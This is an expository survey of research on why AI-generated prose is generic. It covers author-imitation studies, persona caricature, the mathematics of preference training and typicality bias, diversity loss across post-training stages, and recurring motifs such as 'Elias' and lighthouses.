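Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, took writing by 400 ordinary people: journalists, employees of the energy company Enron, bloggers and Reddit users. They gave six models five samples by one person and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for that text in the person's style. Separate software then judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. For GPT-4o, it said yes this often:

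| Kind of text | With no samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% |

The high score for news is weak evidence of imitation, because GPT-4o scored nearly as well without seeing the journalist's writing. The content summary was probably enough. Blogs are the hardest and most informative case, since bloggers follow fewer conventions. Five samples more than doubled the score for blogs, but only to 19 percent.

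Going from two samples to ten changed very little, which doesn't fit well with the theory that each example sharpens the model's estimate of the style. One possible reason is that the theory assumes the model already knows the right concept, which is plausible for "newspaper report" but less so for one unknown blogger. Wang and colleagues also ran every model at a temperature of 0, which favours the most common wording and can't have helped the imitation. When they added the first few lines of the original text to the prompt, an AI-writing detector classified more of the continuations as human (22 percent instead of 9 percent for blogs), but the continuations matched the particular blogger slightly less well.

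Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because their style hardly varied between reviews. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked for a review of another kind of product. They then measured the stylistic distance between the generated review and the person's real ones, and counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below a threshold that separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

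GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5 percent of attempts, Claude Opus in 2.5 percent and Gemini 3 Pro in 32.5 percent. However, Gemini's imitations contained about 700 sentences copied word for word from the samples, even when the prompt forbade copying. The reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences from one group of their reviews in the other.

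Two reviews by different people were 0.37 apart on average, while GPT 5.2's imitations were 0.45 from the person they were supposed to imitate, so a random stranger's review would have been a better imitation. An average reviewer's style should also have been closer than 0.45, so the model wasn't falling back on that. For most of the models, the imitations clustered in their own area, away from the human reviews. Their style is generic in that it is repeated, but it isn't typical of human reviewers.

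### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the content.

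For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to produce each excerpt from its description and the author's name. This is supervised fine-tuning, so the objective was again next-token prediction.

The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the AI passage this often:

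| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI passage 74 percent of the time, the odds ratio is about 8. The table's percentages for prompted models are converted from those ratios.

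A program for detecting AI text flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The density of clichés partly explained why the prompted passages were flagged, but it had no significant effect after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's passages shared few word sequences with the original books, so it hadn't simply memorised them. It also didn't need an especially large body of work from each author, since having more text to train on didn't lead to better imitations.

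This counts against the claim that next-token prediction makes clichés unavoidable, because more next-token prediction, on different text, removed most of the signs that had put trained readers off. In terms of the mixture, 20 excerpts in a prompt are only one influence on the output, alongside everything else the model has learned about how to answer a request. Fine-tuning changes what the model has learned, so an author's name in the prompt leads to prose in that author's style nearly every time.

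The study has limits. Only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, and only for 30 of the 50 authors, so the two columns aren't exactly comparable. The passages were short and came with a detailed outline, which removes much of the work of inventing a story. The human writers were also imitating someone else, and might have done better in their own style. Ted Chiang's complaint about derivative writing still applies to a convincing imitation of Atwood.

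### The average within narrower limits

The last step in the argument is that a detailed prompt improves the result, but the model still produces the most generic text within the limits the user has set. Taken literally, this again confuses a distribution with its average. Suppose a request for a detective story leaves 20 choices open, each with ten equally common options. If the user settles five of those choices, 10¹⁵ stories are still possible, and a sample is one of them. It has one particular detective and one particular murder weapon, not an average of the options.

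The options are rarely equally common. If a third of the fictional detectives in the training text drink too much, a model that matches the text will write a detective who drinks too much about a third of the time, and more often at a low temperature. The objection is therefore right that familiar choices will be frequent when the user gives no instruction.

But the user's details also affect the choices left open, because they change the probabilities of the outputs that fit the prompt. The random chess moves made the rest of the game worse, though they didn't specify how to play it. The "Professor Smith" prompt affected the answers to questions it didn't mention. In the same way, a good first paragraph may make a conventional ending less likely even if it contains nothing about how the story ends.

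A better version of the objection is that a requested style often comes out as a stereotype. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call text a caricature if it can be distinguished from what the model writes for an unspecified person and it exaggerates the features that set the requested person apart, at the expense of the topic. When they asked GPT-4 to discuss computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it talked mostly about identity and activism, whereas it talked about computers when asked to speak as just "a person". Across the groups and topics they tested, caricature was most common for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics.

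Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, measured how much models exaggerate personality traits when answering a questionnaire in character. They asked eight models to play 1,144 invented people, each with up to 26 attributes, including whether the person was high, neutral or low on traits such as extraversion. They compared the "high" and "low" groups using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Among real people, ordinary social groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 on such traits, and psychologists call 2 "huge". Every model that followed its instructions closely had a difference above 6, and Qwen3-32B's was 13.7.

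That comparison is a little unfair, because the prompts told the models to be high or low on the trait that the questionnaire measures. Real people sorted by extraversion would also differ a lot, with the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve about 4.1 apart. But five of the eight models had gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, so their extraverts are more uniformly extraverted than real ones.

The same models could also ignore what they had been told about a person. Across 131 moral dilemmas, the person's politics accounted for at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's answers. On 17 of the dilemmas, one model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer no matter whom it was playing. A model that sampled from the real answers of the people it was asked to imitate would neither exaggerate nor ignore what it had been told about them.

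The mixture formula suggests one source of the stereotypes. A label selects the texts in which it appears, which aren't always by the people it names. For example, the words "in the style of Hemingway" appear at the top of parodies of Hemingway rather than his novels. Descriptions of a group may also come from outsiders, or from members writing about their membership. A model could match all of this text perfectly and still answer a request for the style with its best-known mannerisms. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits the difference between labels and samples, and it would help explain why training on an author's actual books works so much better than naming the author.

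This can't be the whole explanation, because models given real writing samples from Wang and colleagues' bloggers and from the Amazon reviewers still missed their style. All the models in these imitation and persona studies had gone through post-training, which can make a model less responsive to the text in its prompt.

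## How post-training narrows the output

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, while preference training rewards it for giving answers that people rate highly, however common those answers are. If people rate one good answer slightly above another, a model that gives both will match varied text well, but it would earn a higher average rating by always giving the first.

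### The target of preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number, called the reward, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people choose answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

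where R is the reward. With a gap of 0.1, people choose A 52.5 percent of the time, so they hardly have a preference.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. If they did nothing else, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

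Here π stands for the new model's probabilities, π₀ for the starting model's, and β for the size of the penalty. Papers use β in opposite senses, but below, a larger β always means a stronger penalty, which keeps the new model closer to the starting model.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best possible model gives each answer y the probability

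π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Since the reward is in the exponent, a small gap in reward becomes a large ratio of probabilities. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, with rewards 0.1 apart. People choosing between them would split 52.5 to 47.5 in favor of the better one. If β is 0.05, the better answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, which gives it 88 percent of the probability. If β is 0.02, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148, and the better answer gets more than 99 percent.

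*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice, and shows that the formula raises people's preferences to the power 1/β. If 80 percent of people prefer one of two answers and β is 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. The same thing happens to choices nobody cares much about, such as which of two synonyms to use.

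The favoured answer need not be the one that was most common in the training text. Suppose people like "Time is a thief" slightly better than the alternatives, by a reward of 0.1:

| | "river" | "thief" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| β = 0.1 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| β = 0.02 | 2% | 98% | 0.4% |

The last model is as repetitive as the one in the original argument, but it repeats the ending raters liked best and almost never produces the most frequent ending. Its cross-entropy on the original text would be very high.

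When two answers earn the same reward, they keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. This happens in training on mathematics or code, where a program often gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that no choice of β will make the rarer correct answer as likely as the other. If "river" and "thief" both earned a reward of 1, "river" would still be 2.4 times as likely as "thief".

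GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward for good but rare answers. An extra reward of β × log(0.60 / 0.25), which is only 0.044 when β is 0.05, would make "thief" as likely as "river". They applied such bonuses to language models and to models that design molecules, and report that both quality and diversity improved.

Researchers disagree about which half of the training objective narrows the output. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the average reward and says the penalty counteracts it. The second description is more accurate, since without any penalty the optimum would give only top-scoring answers. But the penalty is a clumsy way to preserve variety, because a KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy, and a single coefficient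 therefore controls both how closely the new model follows the old one and how varied its output is. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own coefficient.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the usual objective and with one that gives entropy a higher coefficient, then asked each version for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The version trained with the usual objective kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced other names, but also stray computer code. The version with the higher entropy coefficient wrote about different doctors with far fewer such errors. The researchers still advise against making answers fully proportional to raters' preferences, because some disagreement among raters is noise, and following the majority filters it out.

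### Raters like familiar text

So far the reward could favour anything, including strange and inventive writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it tends to favour the familiar, because people do. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the result typicality bias and write the reward as

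R(y) = true quality + α × log π₀(y) + noise

where π₀ is a base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the post-trained model's probabilities are the base model's raised to the power γ. If α equals β, γ is 2, which has the same effect on a single word as a temperature of 0.5. But this sharpening applies to whole answers and is built into the model, so a user who sets the temperature to 1 still gets the narrowed distribution.

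To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

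This is good evidence that raters more often prefer typical answers, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A base model may give a clear, well-organised answer a higher probability than a muddled one, and raters could prefer it for its clarity. In a second check in *Verbalized Sampling*, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs across four preference datasets. This check has the same weakness, and it also does not control for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets.

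The size of the effect is also uncertain. The test uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate γ. For an answer of 100 tokens, the matching α would be 0.0057. With β at 0.05, γ would then be about 1.11, which sharpens the distribution much less than squaring does. With β at 0.01, γ would be 1.57.

If typicality bias is real, even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the preference for conventional answers, and collecting more ratings wouldn't help, as Skobelev and colleagues note. The bias therefore gives the original argument some support, though for a different reason. Next-token prediction teaches the model which texts are typical without making it favour them beyond their true frequency, and training on raters' preferences then makes it favour them more.

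### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training: asking the model for several responses together with their probabilities. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one every time, but when they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it told five different ones. Their explanation is that the narrowed model still gives its most likely response, but the most likely response to a request for several jokes is a varied set.

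They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, taking 30 samples for each prompt. The scores measure how much the answers differ in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several models:

| Task | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and asking for a list produced 59 to 89 percent of that gain. Human judges rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the list alone produced nearly all the improvement in their ratings. For stories, they rated the list about the same as separate requests (2.76 against 2.74) and the version with probabilities higher, at 3.06.

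The probabilities may not help in general. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses simple questions with many valid answers to compare the method with a plain request for every possible answer. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the valid ones with the plain request and 87 percent when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

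When asked to name a US state, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet mostly give the same few. The researchers compared the models' answers with the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.54 for separate requests and 0.44 for a list, which names every state once. It was only 0.14 for the probabilities the model wrote next to the states. So GPT-4.1 can still produce probabilities close to the frequencies in web text, even though its answers don't follow them. The test used one toy question, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

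Verbalized Sampling uses more computation, long lists lower the quality, and small models sometimes write worse when they must produce several answers and their probabilities. The method also recovers only part of the lost variety. On Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage, the diversity score for direct requests fell from 22.5 percent in the base model to 5.3 percent after preference training. Verbalized Sampling raised it to about 15 percent.

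### Which stage removes the diversity

Tulu 3 lost most of its diversity between the base model and the end of preference training, but earlier studies attributed such losses to different stages. To find out why they disagreed, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one base model, Olmo 3, through three post-training routes. Olmo 3 suits this because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

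The researchers compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model:

- The base model.
- Three versions of Think, which reasons before it answers. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO aims at the same target as RLHF but trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.
- Three versions of Instruct, which answers directly and went through the same stages with different data.
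- Six versions of RL-Zero, which had reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no SFT or DPO.

Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. All used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and the researchers removed the reasoning before comparing answers. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

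| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened in SFT, while Instruct also lost a lot in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. In SFT, Think learned from about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. By the time Think reached DPO, its better and worse answers were already much alike, so DPO had little variety left to remove.

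SFT is next-token prediction with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the largest drop in the study did come from the objective said to make models generic. But that loss rewards matching the training text, whatever the text is. If two models of similar origin write all the examples, and both nearly always continue "Time is a" with "river", the student minimizes its loss by doing the same. The base model learned under this loss to give "landlord" a one in ten thousand chance, and SFT on these examples pushes that chance toward zero.

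The history of Instruct supports this. Its developers started its SFT from Think after SFT, rather than from the base model, when only 38 percent of the diversity remained. After another round of next-token prediction, on more varied examples, the figure was 62 percent. This increase couldn't have happened if next-token prediction always narrowed the output. Skobelev and colleagues likewise conclude that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data, although some researchers think that part of what SFT brings out is a sameness the base model already had.

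The base model's answers were most diverse on story prompts, and post-training removed much of that diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 are identical in meaning and 16 if they have nothing in common. For story prompts it was 6.9 in the base model and about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, even though an AI judge preferred the stories from later in training in over 97 percent of comparisons. The wording of Think's stories became more varied, with a score for the variety of words and phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.80, so a reader who saw just one story might not notice anything generic about it.

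Post-training reduced diversity partly by removing wrong answers, which can vary more than correct ones. The researchers repeated the comparison using only correct answers, which is possible for tasks with checkable answers but not for stories. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the drop in diversity remained, so post-training had mostly removed mistakes. On mathematics, 57 to 64 percent remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent remained.

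RL-Zero's 93 percent is consistent with the formula, even though its developers used no KL penalty. That corresponds to a β of zero, at which the best possible model gives only top-scoring answers. But training stops long before that optimum, every correct answer earned the same reward, and the rewards did not cover creative writing. The result is also not a clear win for skipping the other stages. RL-Zero kept about all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories were no better than the base model's. It solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

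The study covers one family of fairly small models, and Think and Instruct differ in more than the number of sources. But West and Potts (2025) had already reported its general finding about base models in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, where "aligned" means post-trained. Karouzos and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that base models produce more diverse output.

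### When instructions stop working

A narrow default response would matter less if users could easily get something else by asking. A chatbot that suggests recipes with meat is still useful to a vegan if it changes its suggestions when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether models can still adapt in this way after training that favours one side. The experiments concern cultural values rather than literary style.

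The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable courses of action, each expressing one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. For each end of six such scales, they trained a separate copy of the model to choose that end. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Then they asked new questions, some with no hint about which values to follow and some with an explicit instruction to follow the values at one end of the scale.

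With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions that gave no hint, as intended. But as training went on, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, which they had been very good at before. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and the effect was worse when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. It spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training completely. It also reached free-form answers, but more slowly, so some models could still argue for a view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

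The models might have been able to identify the action the instruction called for but failed to choose it, or they might have lost the ability to identify it. To test this, the researchers described one set of values and asked which of the two actions expressed it. Performance on this task fell at a similar rate, and on most questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to match the action to the values.

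They then briefly trained Llama models that had almost completely lost both abilities on the matching task, for both ends of the scale. Both abilities rose to over 90 percent on new questions, while the default answers stayed mostly the same. Some of this may be simple transfer, since the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, but it suggests that developers can give a model a firm default without making it unresponsive to other requests.

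This training was deliberately one-sided, while real assistants learn from a mixture of aims. Nobody has run the same experiment on prose style. If training affects style as it affects values, that would help explain why GPT 5.2, given three of a person's reviews, wrote a fourth that sounded less like that person than a stranger's would.

### Why developers don't train for better prose

The reward formula would work equally well with a reward that favoured original writing. Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo's post-training, explains in the Interconnects essay *Why AI writing is mid* why developers rarely use one. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and it is harder to measure than any of them. Training easily picks up cruder signals, such as raters' liking for long or flattering answers. Good prose also takes longer to read, and many people who produce training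 data earn a fixed amount per item, so they have a reason to hurry. Companies also want their models to sound neutral on sensitive topics, but Lambert thinks the best writing has a clear opinion.

Another of Lambert's reasons is that pooled preferences suppress quirks. In an invented example, one reader gives an odd, funny opening a score of 1.0 and another gives it 0.2, while both give a plain opening 0.7. The odd opening averages 0.6 and the plain one 0.7. If the two were equally likely before training and β is 0.05, the plain opening ends up with 88 percent of the probability, although neither reader thought it was great and one much preferred the odd one. This averaging of readers' scores, not of texts, is probably the closest thing in a language model's training to a lowest common denominator.

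A commenter on *LLMs and Literature* suggests that post-training also narrows the output by teaching the model to treat anything rare as risky, because many errors are rare. The model would then avoid rare choices at every level, from spelling to plot, and lose unusual ideas along with typos. This explanation fits the finding that some of the lost diversity was mistakes, but nobody has tested it directly.

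In Interconnects, Lambert treats base models as evidence that post-training causes the blandness, because they haven't been "squashed to the narrower style". But he finds them too unreliable to be great writers, and expects that a model with a real voice would need a new kind of post-training from start to finish. The essay is a practitioner's opinion and contains no measurements. Its commercial example is GPT-4.5, which by most accounts wrote slightly better prose than its rivals. OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and expensive to run.

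### Elias and the lighthouse

If post-training only exaggerated what was already common, the stories that assistants write most often would also be the most common ones in their training text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by giving four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

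Of the 20,000 stories, 51 percent had a lighthouse and 27 percent had a character named Elias, often the lighthouse keeper. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Altogether, 88.3 percent of the stories contained at least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "librarian".

These words are not common anywhere else. The table gives their frequency per million words in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels, and in the fiction that Olmo 3 saw in each phase of training:

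| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elias" | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| "Elara" | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| "lighthouse" | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

A model that matched its pretraining text would mention Elias about once in 250,000 words. The lighthouse story is therefore generic in that models repeat it, but it is neither the most common story in that text nor an average of the stories there. Typicality bias doesn't easily explain it either, because that bias should favour text to which the base model gives a high probability.

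Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source because Olmo 3's data is public. They found that 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training, or about 3.8 percent, contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 percent of the stories in SFT to 8.0 percent in DPO and 10.9 percent in reinforcement learning. Most of the other stories were very different. Many were fan fiction about cartoons, games and Japanese media, and some were crude or pornographic.

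Frequency in the data can't explain how 3.8 percent became 88 percent. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that developers train their models to avoid adult content and other people's characters, which would leave stories about a gentle old man in a lighthouse among the few safe options. Under the reward formula, a small difference in reward would be enough to cause a jump of about this size. If a model wrote such stories 3.8 percent of the time, and they earned a reward 0.25 higher than the rest, then with β at 0.05 they would make up about 85 percent of its output.

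This is still a guess, because the researchers did not retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared. The 11 words also include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor", so many of those stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses. Only Olmo's data are public, so the researchers couldn't check whether the other three models learned from similar stories.

The models can produce other names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and measured how often two characters drawn at random had the same name. Giving the models a list of forbidden names mostly made them overuse new ones, many of which no real person has. A more effective method had the model write the story with blanks for the names, then asked it for five sets of names with their probabilities,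 as in Verbalized Sampling. A program chose among the sets, avoiding names it had already used often. The chance of a match fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent, and the names stayed almost as realistic as before. The method changes only the names, so other details, such as a lighthouse keeper, may still recur across stories.

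## Evidence that sameness begins in pretraining

Base models write more varied stories than the assistants made from them, so most researchers blame post-training for the sameness. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the sameness is already present after pretraining and that post-training only brings it out. Their paper is the best current evidence that next-token prediction itself makes models generic. West also co-wrote the earlier paper in which base models were more random and creative than post-trained ones.

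### Favourite metaphors

Fortier and colleagues began with 100 open-ended requests that earlier researchers had chosen because models tend to answer them alike. Four models answered each request 50 times after each stage of post-training. The table shows how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
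| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Most of the similarity was already there after SFT, before any preference training. The requests that drew the most uniform answers were also largely the same at each stage. The paper prints one metaphor about time from each model at each stage, and all twelve compare time to a river.

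This test left out the base models, which can't follow such requests, so SFT could have caused the similarity. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed much of the Olmo 3 base model's diversity.

To separate the two explanations, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a format, "[topic] is a [image]", but none was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They also avoided the images the researchers expected for those topics. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Each topic had a clearly dominant image except hope, where the images were more varied.

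Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples, paired with the exact request they would use in the test. The metaphor's image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the answers when it was the most common image for the topic, but in only 1 to 12 percent when it was the sixth most common. Food images, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", did not become common in the answers.

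Most of these runs trained a small add-on to the model, but the researchers repeated some of them with all the model's weights. The table gives the share of answers that used the favourite image in those runs:

| Topic and favourite image | Format only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
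| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The only answer to the request in the fine-tuning data was "sandwich", so a model that matched the data exactly would have given that answer every time. The model kept writing about rivers instead, which is good evidence that pretraining strongly influences what a model says after SFT.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results don't quite support the claim that SFT can't introduce convergence, because the model adopted the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1 percent of the examples. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, since assistants converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data.

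The food examples also made the favourites less common, although no food image replaced them. "Photograph" fell from 79 to 32 percent after the model trained on one metaphor about a cupcake. In the runs with the small add-on, the average share of the favourites fell less, from 39 to 32 percent. These figures suggest that more varied SFT data might help, though Fortier and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem.

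### What "Sure! Happy to help" brings out

The researchers also tested three base models directly. Given the plain prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. For nostalgia, Llama 3.1 wrote "a form of schizophrenia" and "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother".

When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, the answers became much more alike. These were the most common images, each from 100 attempts:

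| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Models from three developers agreed on "shadow" and "bridge" without any post-training, so these preferences must come from pretraining. A list of three familiar metaphors, such as "Love is a battlefield where nobody wins", had a similar effect to the cheerful opening.

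But both prompts also indicate what kind of text should follow. A helpful stranger or a chatbot might begin a quick answer with "Sure! Happy to help", but few poets begin that way. A list of clichés makes another cliché likely. If models infer a style from the prompt, their continuations should converge after these openings and vary more after unusual ones.

Fortier and colleagues tested this too, by changing the example metaphors that came before "time is":

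| Examples in the prompt | "River" | "Thief" | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (rollercoaster, drug, storm) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Less conventional (library, garden, kettle) | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| Mixed (journey, garden, microwave) | 64% | 15% | 21% |

After the less conventional examples, the other answers used 26 different images. The researchers describe such reductions in convergence as moderate, but the drop for time was large. Examples about nature also affected the answers, which described nostalgia as "a mist that veils the landscape" or "a garden of memory that thrives on loss". The base model could write many different metaphors, and the examples influenced which ones it wrote.

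Suppose that "river" appears in 90 percent of metaphors about time in quick, helpful answers, but in only 5 percent of those in literary prose. (These figures are invented.) If the opening makes a quick answer 96 percent likely, a model that matches its training text should use "river" in about 87 percent of its metaphors about time. If the opening makes a quick answer only 25 percent likely, the figure drops to about 26 percent.

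We can't tell whether 87 percent is too high, because the study doesn't include what people write after the same opening. People sometimes converge just as strongly, as when 94 percent of them completed the sentence about the baby's puckered face with "sour". If people also wrote "river" 87 percent of the time, the model would be as repetitive as its sources. If 60 percent of people wrote "river", 25 percent "thief" and 15 percent other images, as in the earlier invented example, the model's collision probability would be at least 1.7 times theirs.

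A preliminary analysis in the study counts against this explanation, because the frequency of images in pretraining text could not by itself predict which ones the models would converge on. If that result holds up, the models aren't simply copying what is common. But an image's overall frequency is a poor guide to how often it follows a particular opening, as with "hive" in the sentence about bees. Fortier and colleagues also list the lack of a direct analysis of pretraining data as a limitation.

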